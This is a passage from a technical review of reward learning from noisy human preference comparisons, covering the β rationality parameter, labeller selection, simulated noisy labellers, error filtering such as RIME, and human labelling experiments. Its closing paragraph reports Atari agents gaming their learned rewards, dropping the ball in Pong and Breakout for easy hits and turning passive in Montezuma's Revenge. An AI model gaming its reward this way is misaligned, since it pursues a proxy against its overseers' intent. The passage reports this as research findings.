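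Barnett and colleagues also prove that the belief converges on the true weights as the number of random questions grows, provided the labellers' β is positive and finite. On average, each answer adds some evidence against any wrong weights that predict a different choice rate. Answers from a random labeller add none, and answers from a perfect labeller add none against wrong weights that still put the two items in the right order.

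They tested the rule on restaurant recommendations. Each restaurant had scores from 1 to 10 for cleanliness and spiciness and was either vegan-friendly or not, and the weight on each of these three features lay between −10 and 10. The program could query 21 simulated labellers, with β evenly spaced from 0 to 4, and it made 100 queries about random pairs of restaurants. Over 100 runs, choosing the labeller by either score led to more accurate beliefs than always querying the most rational one, querying one at random, or always querying one with β = 1. The program started with high-β labellers, which established the order of the options, and moved to lower-β ones as its belief narrowed.

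The less rational labellers in this experiment made almost all their mistakes on pairs with similar rewards. Two random restaurants typically differ in reward by about 30, and on such a pair even the labeller with β = 0.2, the lowest value above zero, errs only about once in 400 answers.

Part of the advantage may also come from learning the overall scale of the weights, which affects the squared error but not the ranking of restaurants, so no recommendation depends on it. Learning the scale requires errors in the answers. Perfect answers to many different questions would generally determine the ratios between the weights, through trade-offs between features, and those ratios are enough to rank restaurants.

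Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, give an example in which the sizes of the values do matter. A program recommends AI conferences to a student, for whom application papers are worth 8, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. One conference has 80% application and 20% theory papers, for an average value of 6.6. Another has 20% application and 80% benchmark papers, for an average of 5.6. If application papers were worth 6, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, so the second conference would be better even though the order of the three types would be the same.

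The program can ask professors with β = 0, 0.01 or 50. Freedman and colleagues point out that the professor with β = 0.01 can sometimes be more informative than the one with β = 50, because the latter practically never errs. This is true in principle, but the professor with β = 0.01 picks application papers over benchmark papers 50.7% of the time if application papers are worth 8 and 50.2% if they are worth 6. Telling the two values apart would take about 66,000 questions with this professor and about 20 with a professor with β = 1.

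In simulations of 1,000 steps, their program estimated the papers' values more accurately than methods that asked questions only during a fixed period at the start. The noisy professor's answers can hardly explain this, since even 1,000 of them carry almost no information. The fixed-period methods relied on that professor.

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) presents a method for choosing the question and the labeller together. Its measure of information contains the same factor, $\beta^2 p(1-p)$, and the paper proves that the most rational labeller is not always the most informative. Liu, Shi and Sun conclude that developers should not ask only lawyers and judges to compare answers to legal questions. But in their model all labellers share a reward function and differ only in how often they err, so the theorem doesn't show that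 people from other fields contribute a useful perspective.

Their simulations give little support for asking noisier labellers either. After 1,000 labels, the average error in the fitted weights was 1.25 when the program chose both questions and labellers, 1.48 when it chose only the questions, 2.16 when it chose only the labellers, and 3.30 when it chose neither. The results also improved when β ranged from 0 to 3 instead of 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the wider choice of labellers, but the wider range also includes labellers who are more rational. The two options differed in reward by only about 0.26 on average. The most informative β for that difference would be around 9, so on a typical pair the most rational labeller was also the most informative.

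### When the program doesn't know β

All these calculations assume that β, which sets how error-prone each labeller is, is known. If it were unknown, the errors on a single pair could be used to estimate only the product of β and the difference in reward.

An even split is just as ambiguous. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* distinguishes pairs that are hard to compare because the options are close from pairs that are hard because the difference is hidden, as when a fluent answer is subtly misleading. In the second case, the labels may split evenly even though one answer is much better. A program that selects the pairs with the least predictable labels may then keep requesting uninformative labels.

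One remedy is to measure β on a pair of outcomes whose difference in value is known. If the program is given that losing is worth 10 less than the safe outcome, then for a labeller with β = 0.24, about 900 labels on that pair are enough to estimate β with a standard error of 5%. Freedman and colleagues prove that labels on one shared pair reveal the labellers' relative values of β, and that a known difference also reveals the values themselves.

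They tested the comparison with simulated labellers whose true β values were 0.01 and 1, and rescaled the estimates so that the larger was 1. The mean squared error was 0.061, which they consider accurate, but this corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25, or 25 times the noisier labeller's true β. A program that used such an estimate to convert that labeller's errors into reward differences could get those differences wrong by a similar factor.

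Liu and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset of judgments of chatbot answers, to estimate β for 14 groups of people and 22 topics. To fix the units, they set β to 1 for every group on the first topic. This assumes that all groups are equally careful on that topic, which can't be checked from the labels.

They also tested the program with wrong values of β, made by adding random amounts of up to 3 to true values between 0 and 2. The results remained stable. But they describe using the wrong values only to select questions and labellers, so the test doesn't show what happens when the program also uses them to infer the rewards.

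### Guessing too high or too low

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) studied that question directly. An agent moved around a 10-by-10 grid with tiles of four colours, and the program had to infer the reward for each colour, given 1,000 candidate reward functions. It learned from comparisons of trajectories, demonstrations, or a person's choice of when to stop the agent.

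The simulated person had a known β. One version of the program always assumed β = 1, another used the true value, and a third fitted β in a calibration phase. In that phase, the person gave five answers for each of four known reward functions. Each version then received five answers about an unknown reward function. Ghosal and colleagues measured regret on a scale where 0 means the agent does as well as with the true rewards and 1 means it does no better than a random policy.

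When the person was much noisier than β = 1 implies, assuming β = 1 led to high regret, while fitting β worked about as well as knowing it. When the person was more rational than the program assumed, regret hardly increased. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend underestimating β rather than overestimating it when β is uncertain.

A small calculation shows how this asymmetry can arise. Suppose one option is better by 3 and the labeller has β = 0.2, so they pick it 65% of the time. The program receives 13 labels for the better option and 7 against. It compares two hypotheses, a difference of 3 and a tie, which it initially treats as equally likely. If it uses the true β, it gives the correct hypothesis a probability of 71%. If it assumes β = 0.05, the probability is 60%. But if it assumes β = 1, the probability falls to 0.03%, because a labeller that accurate would almost never make seven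 mistakes in 20 labels on such a pair.

Ghosal and colleagues support their recommendation with three short proofs. One shows that when the person picks a worse option, the probability the program assigns to this choice under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. Another shows that the program becomes more confident as the assumed β rises.

The remaining proof is meant to show that if the labeller never errs, the true reward fits the answers best whatever β the program assumes. But it leaves out the denominator of the choice formula, and the gamble is a counterexample. If winning is worth 9 and the labeller always picks it over the safe outcome, a value of 11 fits the answers better for any positive, finite β, because it predicts even fewer errors. A low β may still be a cautious choice for finding the right order of rewards, but it doesn't ensure that their sizes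 are right.

The simulations support the same conclusion. When the assumed β was too low, the reward estimates became less accurate, even though regret stayed low. The agent could often behave well in the grid with inaccurate reward estimates, but it may not in the gamble.

Suppose the true β is 0.24 and the program is given the correct value of losing, −10. If it assumes β = 0.2, it will estimate the value of winning as 10.8 when the true value is 9, and gamble when it should play safe. If it assumes β = 0.3, it will estimate 8.8 when the true value is 11, and play safe when it should gamble. The error cancels only if the program also learns the value of losing from the same labeller, using the same wrong β.

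*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for learning from demonstrations in grid worlds. The researchers simulated experts ranging from random to optimal and trained a program with every combination of true and assumed β. With little data, the program did best when trained on the assumption that the expert was less rational than they were.

### Labellers with systematic biases

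Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people whose mistakes follow a pattern, such as giving too little weight to later rewards or paying attention mainly to the most intense moments. Fitting β still helped with both biases in demonstrations. When they combined the two, regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 for a program given the exact biases. But fitting β didn't help when the simulated person was too optimistic about what would happen next.

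A good fit also didn't guarantee that the program could identify the right reward. When the simulated person almost ignored later rewards, the standard choice model described their demonstrations well, and the fitted β was similar across reward functions. But the program couldn't identify the true reward, because many others explained the behaviour equally well.

The best kind of question also depended on β. Demonstrations were the most informative feedback from a highly rational person because they let the person choose among many actions. A noisy person's demonstrations often revealed little, so a well-chosen comparison between two options was more informative. In a simulation where the person was much better at comparing than at demonstrating, a program that assumed β = 1 for every kind of feedback often asked the wrong kind of question.

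Finally, the researchers told seven people aged 21 to 58 to follow five reward functions. For each function, they gave five comparisons and five demonstrations, with the controls for the demonstrations made deliberately slippery. The program fitted β to each person's answers for four of the reward functions and then tried to infer the fifth.

Using the fitted β instead of β = 1 lowered regret for demonstrations, especially when the program could choose between the two kinds of question. It made little difference for comparisons, because people answered those almost perfectly. The study therefore supports calibrating β for a difficult task, but gives little evidence on whether errors in comparisons measure preference strength.

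### Uncertain outcomes instead of errors

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, reach a conclusion that sounds similar, but their main result concerns people who make no errors. A doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let $q$ be the probability that the patient is having one, $c$ the cost of treating someone who isn't, and $1-c$ the cost of failing to treat someone who is. The doctor should treat if

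$$(1-q)\,c \le q\,(1-c) \quad\Leftrightarrow\quad q \ge c$$

The threshold at which the doctor starts to treat therefore reveals how they weigh the two kinds of mistake. A doctor who treats at a risk of 30% but not at 20% has a $c$ between 0.2 and 0.3, so they consider a missed heart attack 2.3 to 4 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

If tests always showed who was having a heart attack, every doctor would treat exactly those patients, whatever their $c$. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can then determine $c$ from any number of decisions. When the tests leave some uncertainty, the number of decisions needed depends on how often the risk is close to the threshold. If all levels of risk are equally common, 74 decisions are enough to estimate $c$ to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Halving the margin requires twice as many decisions, whereas halving the standard error of an estimate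 based on error rates requires four times as many labels.

The doctor will sometimes treat a healthy patient, but that was the best decision given what the doctor knew, so it isn't an error in the way a noisy label is. The information comes from a choice between risks, as it does when a labeller compares lotteries. One such choice can settle whether winning is worth 11 or 9, whereas settling it by comparing winning with the safe outcome takes hundreds of noisy labels.

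Laidlaw and Russell model imperfect doctors as making the best use of only part of the evidence, such as blood pressure and heart rate. They set aside the usual model of noisy choice because it treats mistakes as random, and they would not expect a doctor to randomly leave obvious heart attacks untreated. Learning takes about as many decisions as before if the doctor's sources of evidence are specified in advance, but the number can grow with the inverse square of the margin if the program has to infer them.

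This method doesn't require a value for β, but it does require the probabilities behind each decision, which Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge are rarely known in practice. The doctor also has to judge those probabilities correctly. Suppose a doctor starts treating at what they believe is a 30% risk, when the true risk is 20%. A program that uses the true risk will calculate that a missed heart attack matters 4 times as much to the doctor as an unnecessary treatment, when the real figure is 2.3.

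## Simulation: how agents trained on noisy labels perform

In the small simulations described so far, the learning program fitted a few weights or chose from a list of candidate rewards, and it often knew β. Researchers have also simulated the full procedure, in which a neural network learns the reward from labels generated by a program and an agent trains on that reward. In these experiments, label errors have usually made the agent perform worse. This seems to conflict with the theorems, in which noisy comparisons carry more information than error-free ones.

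### Six simulated labellers

Earlier studies often simulated a labeller who always picks the segment with the higher return. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, considered this unrealistic and built a benchmark around labellers with some human weaknesses. Their labelling program knows the true reward function and handles each pair of segments in four steps:

1. If neither segment's return reaches a minimum, it skips the pair, like a person who sees nothing good in either clip.
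2. If the two returns differ by less than a threshold, it answers "equal".
3. Otherwise it draws a choice from the logistic formula. Rewards near the end of a segment can count for more than earlier ones, because people may remember the end of a clip best.
4. It reverses the choice with probability ε.

For segments of $H$ steps, the formula in the third step is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\,(r_t^A - r_t^B)}}$$

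where $r_t^A$ is the true reward at step $t$ of segment A, and γ sets how quickly the weight of earlier steps fades.

Lee and colleagues built five noisy labellers, each by changing one thing about an error-free labeller. The logistic labeller has β = 1. The random-flip labeller has ε = 0.1, so it reverses 10% of labels, twice the 5% implied by Christiano and colleagues' assumption. The short-sighted labeller has γ = 0.9, which gives the last ten steps of a 50-step segment 65% of the total weight and the first 25 steps only 7%. Of the other two labellers, one skips some pairs and the other answers "equal" for some. Their thresholds are a tenth of the current agent's average reward over the length of a segment, so they rise as the agent improves.

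Suppose the agent currently earns 20 per segment, which puts both thresholds at 2. The table shows how five of the labellers would treat three pairs.

| Labeller | Returns of 20 and 17 | Returns of 20 and 19 | Returns of 1.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free | Picks the better one | Picks the better one | Picks the better one |
| Logistic | Picks the better one 95% of the time | 73% | 73% |
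| Random flip | Picks the better one 90% of the time | 90% | 90% |
| Equal | Picks the better one | Answers "equal" | Answers "equal" |
| Skip | Picks the better one | Picks the better one | Gives no label |

### Agents trained on their labels

In 2021, Lee and colleagues tested the labellers on two simulated walking robots, Walker (two legs) and Quadruped (four legs), and on a simulated robot arm that had to press a button or sweep an object into a hole. They used two algorithms. One was an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. The other, PEBBLE, lets the agent explore before labelling starts, so the first clips show varied behaviour. PEBBLE received 500 to 2,000 labels for walking and 10,000 to 20,000 for the arm.

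Both algorithms did fairly well with the error-free, "equal" and skipping labellers, but often did poorly with the logistic and random-flip labellers. Softening every label from 1 and 0 to 0.95 and 0.05, a common protection against wrong labels, made little difference. On harder tasks such as Quadruped, labellers who answered "equal" or skipped pairs produced better agents than the error-free labeller.

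*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) repeated part of this comparison with PEBBLE and a later algorithm, MRN. The table gives the average return for the walking robots and the success rate for an arm that hammers a screw into a wall.

| Labeller | Walker, PEBBLE | Quadruped, PEBBLE | Quadruped, MRN | Hammer, PEBBLE | Hammer, MRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 877 | 620 | 683 | 37% | 67% |
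| Equal | 931 | 743 | 667 | 53% | 44% |
| Skip | 904 | 776 | 653 | 55% | 52% |
| Short-sighted | 763 | 623 | 526 | 48% | 42% |

PEBBLE earned higher returns with "equal" labels or skipping than with perfect labels on all three tasks, but MRN earned lower returns with them on both tasks shown. Each figure averages only five runs, which varied widely. Skipping raised PEBBLE's return on Quadruped by 156, with a standard error of about 90. Random flips had a much clearer effect, with PEBBLE's return on Quadruped averaging 209 across flip rates from 10% to 30%.

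Ties may help because they carry a little information about the size of the gap between two segments. An error-free choice gives only the segments' order, but the answer "equal" shows that the gap is below a threshold. Lee and colleagues also found that PEBBLE performed better on the Quadruped walking task when it selected pairs for which its reward networks' predictions were uncertain, even though the labeller called more of those pairs equal.

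### Labels with and without errors in grid worlds

Knox and colleagues ran a simulation that bears more directly on the theory, because their labellers erred exactly as the choice model predicts. They generated 100 small grid worlds in which a delivery van has to reach a destination and every action has a deterministic result. Each segment started in a random cell and contained three random actions. One labeller compared segments by partial return and another by regret, and each had an error-free version and a logistic version. The researchers then fitted rewards to the labels, using the logistic version of the model that had produced them.

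Knox and colleagues counted a world as solved if the van's policy scored above 0.9, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 1. The regret model solved more worlds than the partial-return model at every number of labels, with and without errors, and 86% of these comparisons were significant at the 5% level. The tests compare the two models with each other, so they don't establish whether errors helped or hurt either one. The researchers expect errors to matter more for partial returns, where the errors supply the proportions between rewards. They presume that the regret model can also benefit from errors in some contexts.

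Errors were unlikely to help in these worlds. No action had an uncertain result, so the gamble could not arise. Rewards in this kind of task can also be so far apart that errors are too rare to show the size of the difference. In the version that Knox and colleagues later showed to people, reaching the destination earned 50 points and an ordinary step lost 1 or 2. A logistic labeller with β = 1 errs less than once in 10²¹ answers when the returns differ by 50. Its errors would show how much worse one road surface is than another, but not how much the destination is worth.

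### Filtering out the errors

Many engineers treat wrong labels as something to remove. The method that Cheng and colleagues call RIME does this by checking each label against the reward network's own prediction. It rests on a simple bound. If the loss on every correct label is at most $\rho$, then the loss on a reversed label is at least

$$-\ln\left(1-e^{-\rho}\right)$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, the network gives each correct label a probability of at least 90.5%. A reversed label therefore gets at most 9.5%, so its loss is at least 2.35. RIME ignores labels whose loss exceeds a threshold of this kind plus a margin that shrinks during training. But if the loss exceeds 6.9 (a probability below 0.1%), RIME reverses the label and uses it. RIME also trains the network before the first labels arrive, so that its early predictions are not arbitrary.

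With 30% of labels flipped at random, RIME raised the average return on Walker from PEBBLE's 431 to 741, and success at pressing the button from 22% to 80%. But more flips still lowered its performance. With 500 labels on Walker, its return fell from 909 at a 10% flip rate to 493 at 30%, and doubling the labels at 30% raised it only to 741. Information theory suggests why doubling was not enough. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, a label carries 0.53 bits about which segment is better at a 10% flip rate and 0.12 bits at 30%, so making up the difference would take about four and a half times as many labels.

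This kind of filter suits random flips, but it would damage a measurement based on logistic errors. When two returns differ by 3, a logistic labeller picks the worse segment 5% of the time, and each of these labels has a loss of 3.05 even if the network has learned the difference exactly. If the filter removes them, the remaining labels look error-free and the fitted difference can grow without limit, so the size of the gap is lost even though the order of the segments becomes clearer.

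Cheng and colleagues also had five students with no background in robotics label 100 pairs of clips to teach a one-legged robot to backflip. Nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with a reward function that experts had written by hand. The robot trained with RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed the one trained with PEBBLE. But the 40% figure may overstate the students' errors, because the hand-written reward function came from Christiano and colleagues, whose robot flipped less elegantly when trained on that function than when trained on human judgments.

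### Errors that depend on the segments

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME with label errors that depended on features of the segments. They reversed 10% to 40% of the labels. Some simulations reversed labels mainly on pairs that looked alike. Others targeted pairs in which the robot used much more force in its joints in one segment than in the other, or pairs for which the reward network predicted nearly equal returns. The table gives RIME's average return when 30% of labels were wrong.

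| Labels reversed | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| On similar segments | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| On segments that differ in force | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| On segments with close predicted returns | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| On segments that are similar and have close predicted returns | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Targeted errors did less harm than random flips on Walker but more on the other two robots. At an error rate of 10%, eight kinds of targeted error led to a lower return than random flips in 20 of 24 comparisons, but at 20% they did so in only 11. Each result is the average of five runs that varied widely, so many of the individual differences could be due to chance.

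In the logistic model, errors are more common on close pairs, but most labels are still right. A labeller who compares two segments 0.1 apart picks the better one 52% of the time. Li and colleagues' simulation instead reversed every label on the pairs with the closest predictions and none on the others. Labels that are always wrong teach the program the wrong order, and collecting more of them only makes it more confident in that order. The simulation also measured closeness by the network's current predictions rather than by the true rewards.

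Li and colleagues conclude that methods with no protection against label errors outperformed RIME in most settings. They compared RIME with PEBBLE and two methods derived from it, RUNE and SURF, across eight kinds of error (including random flips) and four error rates. In their tables of final returns, at least one of the three beat RIME in 26 of 32 settings on Cheetah, 16 on Walker and 9 on Quadruped. The paper's text gives higher shares than its tables. If all four methods were equally good, at least one of the other three would beat RIME in about 24 of 32 settings, so RIME did better than that on Walker and Quadruped. The results do show that its advantage under random flips doesn't reliably carry over to other kinds of error.

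Li and colleagues also used vision-language models from the Qwen 2.5 VL family as labellers. In a task where a cart has to balance a pole, the smallest model gave the wrong answer 46% of the time, mostly on pairs of nearly identical images. An agent trained on its labels scored −201, where 0 would be perfect. With random flips at the same rate, the agent scored −2,237. This gap is expected if errors on close pairs leave the large differences intact, because random flips at a rate of 46% leave only about 0.005 bits of information in each label. The two larger models erred on 7% and 0.8% of pairs. At those rates, random flips led to slightly better scores than the models' own errors, though they ran these versions only once. In a harder football task, none of the models' labels were good enough to train a robot arm to score a goal, and even the largest model erred on 30% of pairs.

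### A third of the labels wrong

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) simulates label errors that follow the logistic, or Bradley-Terry, model. The researchers sampled 600 chatbot answers to each of 1,000 prompts, grouped them into 300,000 pairs, and used scores from a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. In one version of the data, the answer with the higher score always won. In the other, they drew each label from the Bradley-Terry formula, and 33.6% of the labels differed from their error-free versions. The error rate would be the same if the scores in every pair differed by 0.68, so many of the pairs must have been close.

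They trained reward models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on both versions. Each model then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts, and the large model's score was used to measure how much more true reward the chosen answer had than an average one. Their theory predicts that the best achievable gain grows with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of labels. Between 600 and 300,000 labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40%.

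Aouad and colleagues prove that this growth law holds with and without logistic errors. For noisy labels, their proof scores each answer by the share of comparisons it wins, so the errors average out as comparisons accumulate. The proof doesn't use the errors to measure anything. The upper limit on the gain is the same in both cases, and only the guaranteed minimum depends on the amount of noise.

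In the experiments, the curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the smaller model's gains with error-free labels and 95.1% with noisy ones. For the larger model, the figures were 98.9% and 96.3%. Aouad and colleagues suspect that with noisy labels, the pattern becomes clean only at larger numbers. These percentages measure how well the curve's shape fits the gains, not how much the errors reduced the reward.

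### Why errors can inform and still do harm

Much of the apparent clash with theory disappears once we separate the kinds of error. Random flips carry no information about the strength of a preference, so theory predicts that they only do harm, and they did. Li and colleagues' targeted reversals can destroy even the order of preference. The results with logistic errors still need explaining, especially those from Lee and colleagues' labeller with β = 1. A wrong choice model can't explain those, because the program fitted the same formula that produced the labels.

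The number of labels is a better explanation. The theorems assume unlimited data, but an agent in training has to learn the order of many segments from a few hundred or a few thousand labels. If two returns differ by 1, one error-free label is enough to tell which is higher. With a logistic labeller at β = 1, it takes 11 labels for the majority to be right 95% of the time. PEBBLE had at most 2,000 labels for a walking task, spread over many different pairs. It also favoured pairs on which its networks disagreed. If those pairs often had close returns, as the larger number of ties suggests, a logistic labeller would also have made the most errors on them.

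The tasks required little knowledge of how much better one option was than another. In the simulators for walking and for the robot arm, an action in a given state has only one result, so the agent never has to weigh a likely gain against an unlikely loss. Picking the best of several chatbot answers requires knowing only their order. The sizes of the differences could still matter in the robot tasks when clips are too short to show a whole decision, as they did for the agent leaving a building. But a walking robot can improve a great deal just by moving from plainly worse to plainly better behaviour.

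Aouad and colleagues did include a test that uses the size of the scores. They weighted each answer's probability by the exponential of its score, as standard chatbot training does in theory, instead of taking the top answer. The gains followed nearly the same curve. But they reported the best result over many strengths of this adjustment, which removes the effect of scores being on the wrong scale, and they did not check whether the relative gaps between scores were right.

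These experiments measured true return, success rates or the true reward of the chosen answer, not how well the programs recovered preference strength. An agent can do well on all of these measures even if its learned rewards misstate how much better one option is than another. Ghosal and colleagues saw this in their grid world, where regret stayed low while the reward estimates became less accurate. Lee and colleagues plotted learned rewards against true ones and found them reasonably well aligned apart from scale, but only for the error-free labeller.

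Setting β = 1 also produces different error rates in different tasks. Lee and colleagues adapted the thresholds for skipping and for "equal" to each task because the tasks use different reward scales, but kept β fixed. If two segments differ by 5 in reward, the logistic labeller errs 0.7% of the time. If the task's rewards were a tenth as large, it would err 38% of the time on the same pair. A poor result with this labeller may therefore be due as much to the scale of the reward as to the kind of error.

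### A direct test

To test the theory, researchers could train an agent on the earlier gamble. Losing would be worth −10 in every run, and winning would be worth 9 in half of the runs and 11 in the other half. One labeller would make no errors, another would be logistic with β = 0.24, and a third would reverse 8% of its labels at random, which is close to the logistic labeller's error rate on these pairs. The researchers would record whether the agent chose the better action and how accurately the program recovered the ratio between the value of winning and the penalty for losing.

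In theory, an agent trained on either error-free labels or labels with random flips should have to guess which action is better, however many labels it receives. With logistic labels, the agent should choose the better action more than 90% of the time after about 800 labels on each of two pairs (winning against safe, and safe against losing), even if the program doesn't know β.

The researchers would have to control how many labels each pair receives, because the gap in value that a program fits to error-free labels depends on how many there are. A program trained on more labels about winning than about losing would overestimate the value of winning and might gamble for that reason alone.

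Two additions to the simulation would separate the possible explanations. In a second version of the task, the agent could choose winning directly, so that knowing the order of the outcomes is enough. The error-free labeller should do best there, especially with few labels. A fourth labeller could report its choice probabilities instead of sampling an answer, for example 0.93 for winning and 0.07 for the safe outcome if winning is worth 11. On average, these weights give the program the same loss as the logistic labeller's answers, but without the random variation from sampling. If the agent learned well from the probabilities and badly from the sampled answers, the bad results would be due to too few labels, not a lack of information in the errors.

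## Experiments with people: do errors follow the size of the difference?

The simulated labeller made errors according to a formula. Experiments are needed to show whether people make fewer errors as the difference between two options grows, and whether the same curve relates error rate to difference across pairs.

Researchers first used money to test whether people choose more consistently when the difference between options is larger. For *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (1951), Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee repeatedly offered people the same small bets on dice. As the prize rose, the share of offers people accepted rose gradually instead of jumping from none to all at a single amount. They were therefore least consistent when a bet was barely worth taking or barely worth refusing.

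Clips of behaviour have no visible value, unlike prizes measured in cents. To run the test with clips, researchers teach people a reward function and ask them to judge by it, so that the difference in reward between the two clips in every pair is known.

### A delivery game with known rewards

Knox and colleagues collected comparisons from 143 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. In their game, a van drives around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, and either one ends the run. Each move loses 1 point on plain road and 2 on brick. Some cells also hold a coin, which adds 1 point, or a roadblock, which subtracts 1. Participants learned these values as dollar amounts and practised by driving the van themselves. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips, and could also answer "same" or "can't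 tell".

The game makes bad driving easy to recognise but the best route hard to work out. After dropping the "can't tell" answers and the people who failed either of two checks, the researchers had 1,812 labels from 50 people on 1,245 different pairs. That is about 1.5 labels per pair, so any curve has to come from pooling pairs with similar differences.

Whether a label is an error depends on which quantity people compare. Suppose the best route to the destination runs east over brick. In clip A, the van drives three cells west on plain road. In clip B, it starts from the same cell and drives three cells east over the brick. A has a partial return of −3 and B has −6, so A is better by 3 points under the partial-return model. Under the regret model, B is better by 6 points. B has no regret because it follows the best route, while A has a regret of 6 because the van loses 3 points driving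 west and will lose another 3 getting back.

If a labeller picks B 88% of the time, the error rate is 12% under the regret model and 88% under the partial-return model. A program that wrongly treats regret as reward may infer from these labels that brick is better than plain road.

### Which difference the choices followed

To compare the two models, Knox and colleagues gave each one the true rewards and fitted only the scale, β. They fitted it on nine tenths of the labels and measured the loss on the remaining tenth, repeating this until each tenth had been held out once. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.69. The partial-return model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57.

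Both models leave a lot unexplained. Ignoring ties, a model that predicts every choice with the same confidence has a loss of 0.62 if it is right 69% of the time and 0.57 if it is right 74% of the time. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models favour different clips. This makes the models easier to tell apart, but the difference in loss would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs.

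A second test doesn't depend on the shape of the link function. The researchers looked separately at pairs whose partial returns differed by exactly 1 point and pairs whose partial returns differed by exactly 2. If people compared only partial returns, nothing else about the clips should affect their choices within each group. But in both groups, people tended to choose the clip that did more to improve the van's prospects, with a correlation of at least 0.3 (p < 0.0001). No function of partial return alone can produce this pattern.

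Knox and colleagues also plotted the share of people who chose each clip against two differences between the clips, one in partial return and one in how much the van's prospects changed. The two add up to the difference in regret. Judged by eye, the shares changed with this sum, as the regret model predicts.

Regret doesn't fully explain people's choices either. A model with separate weights for the partial return, the value of the final position and the value of the starting position lowered the loss to 0.55. The fitted weights were 0.34, 0.32 and −0.18. The regret model requires all three to be the same size, so people adjusted for the starting position only about half as much as it assumes. Suppose two clips show flawless driving and have the same partial return, but one starts and ends 10 points closer to the destination. Their regret is equal, but the fitted weights predict that people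 choose the closer van 80% of the time.

When the researchers learned rewards from the human labels, choosing the wrong model mattered less than these results suggest. With about 180 labels or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With 18 to 90 labels, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. The partial-return model again needed some clips that ended early in order to determine the constant added to every reward.

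### Mistakes on easy pairs

The fitted weights also show how quickly errors should become rarer as the difference between clips grows. If two clips start in the same cell, the starting value cancels, and each point of difference adds about a third to the log-odds. The table shows the resulting choice rates, with and without the 10% chance of a random answer that Christiano and colleagues assumed.

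| Difference in regret | Logistic errors only | With a 10% chance of a random answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 58% | 57% |
| 3 points | 73% | 71% |
| 6 points | 88% | 84% |
| 12 points | 98% | 93% |
| 50 points | more than 99.9999% | 95% |

The two columns barely differ for small gaps, so evidence for random answers has to come from large gaps. Knox and colleagues fitted a constant chance of a random answer and were surprised that the loss of all three models stayed the same to three decimal places. They also point out that Christiano and colleagues never explained how they chose 10%.

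The filtering may explain this result. Of the 143 participants, 58 scored too low on a quiz about the rules. At least once, 35 of the remaining 85 preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. The researchers took this as a sign of inattention or poor understanding and removed all of these people's answers. A crash lowers the score by at least 50 points. For a gap of that size, the logistic curve predicts about one error in 17 million answers, yet 41% of the people who passed the quiz made such an error.

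The rate of lapses behind this figure could still be modest. If each person saw five pairs with a sheep and answered 10% of them wrongly, 41% of people would make at least one mistake. But removing these people also removed the clearest evidence of random answers from the data. The fit therefore supports a curve without a floor for 50 careful people, but is weak evidence about labellers in general. In Ghosal and colleagues' small user study, by contrast, people answered comparisons almost perfectly, so the rate of lapses probably varies a great deal with the task and the people.

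Pooling people's labels can also make the error rate appear to have a floor, even when nobody answers at random. Suppose half the labellers have β = 1 and half have β = 0.1. Together they pick the better option 76% of the time when the difference is 3, and 87% of the time when it is 10. A single logistic curve fitted to the 76% figure would predict 98% at a difference of 10. A program given only the pooled labels could therefore misattribute the less careful half's errors to occasional lapses by everyone.

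### People and simulated labellers in Atari games

The early Atari experiments compared people with error-free simulated labellers, but they measured the effect on the agent and didn't sort errors by the size of the difference between clips. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that human labels were usually about as useful as simulated ones or slightly less so. On simulated robots, human labels ranged from half as efficient to equally efficient, except that a four-legged robot called Ant learned better from people, apparently because they were instructed to prefer clips in which it was "standing upright".

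On most of the Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 human labels often did about as well as agents trained on 3,300 simulated ones. Random flips alone could explain this gap if about 8% of labels were flipped, because each label would then carry 0.6 bits instead of 1. But Christiano and colleagues also suggest that contractors disagreed with one another and worked at uneven rates, which left too many labels on similar clips. Each task had only one run with human labels, so the comparison is rough.

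In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) reported that contractors who compared 1.7-second clips made mistakes 5% to 10% of the time. Their agents first imitated an expert player and then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons. The researchers also added mistakes to simulated labels at several rates to test the effect on performance. Rates of 5% to 10% had little effect in most games but significantly reduced performance in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Rewards are rare in that game, so most pairs contain no points, and an agent probably depends on a few informative labels.

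Some labels that disagreed with the game's score were correct reports of what the person wanted, not careless mistakes. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the score has no penalty for dying, but the labeller marked down clips in which the character died, and the agent became passive. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit on the restart.

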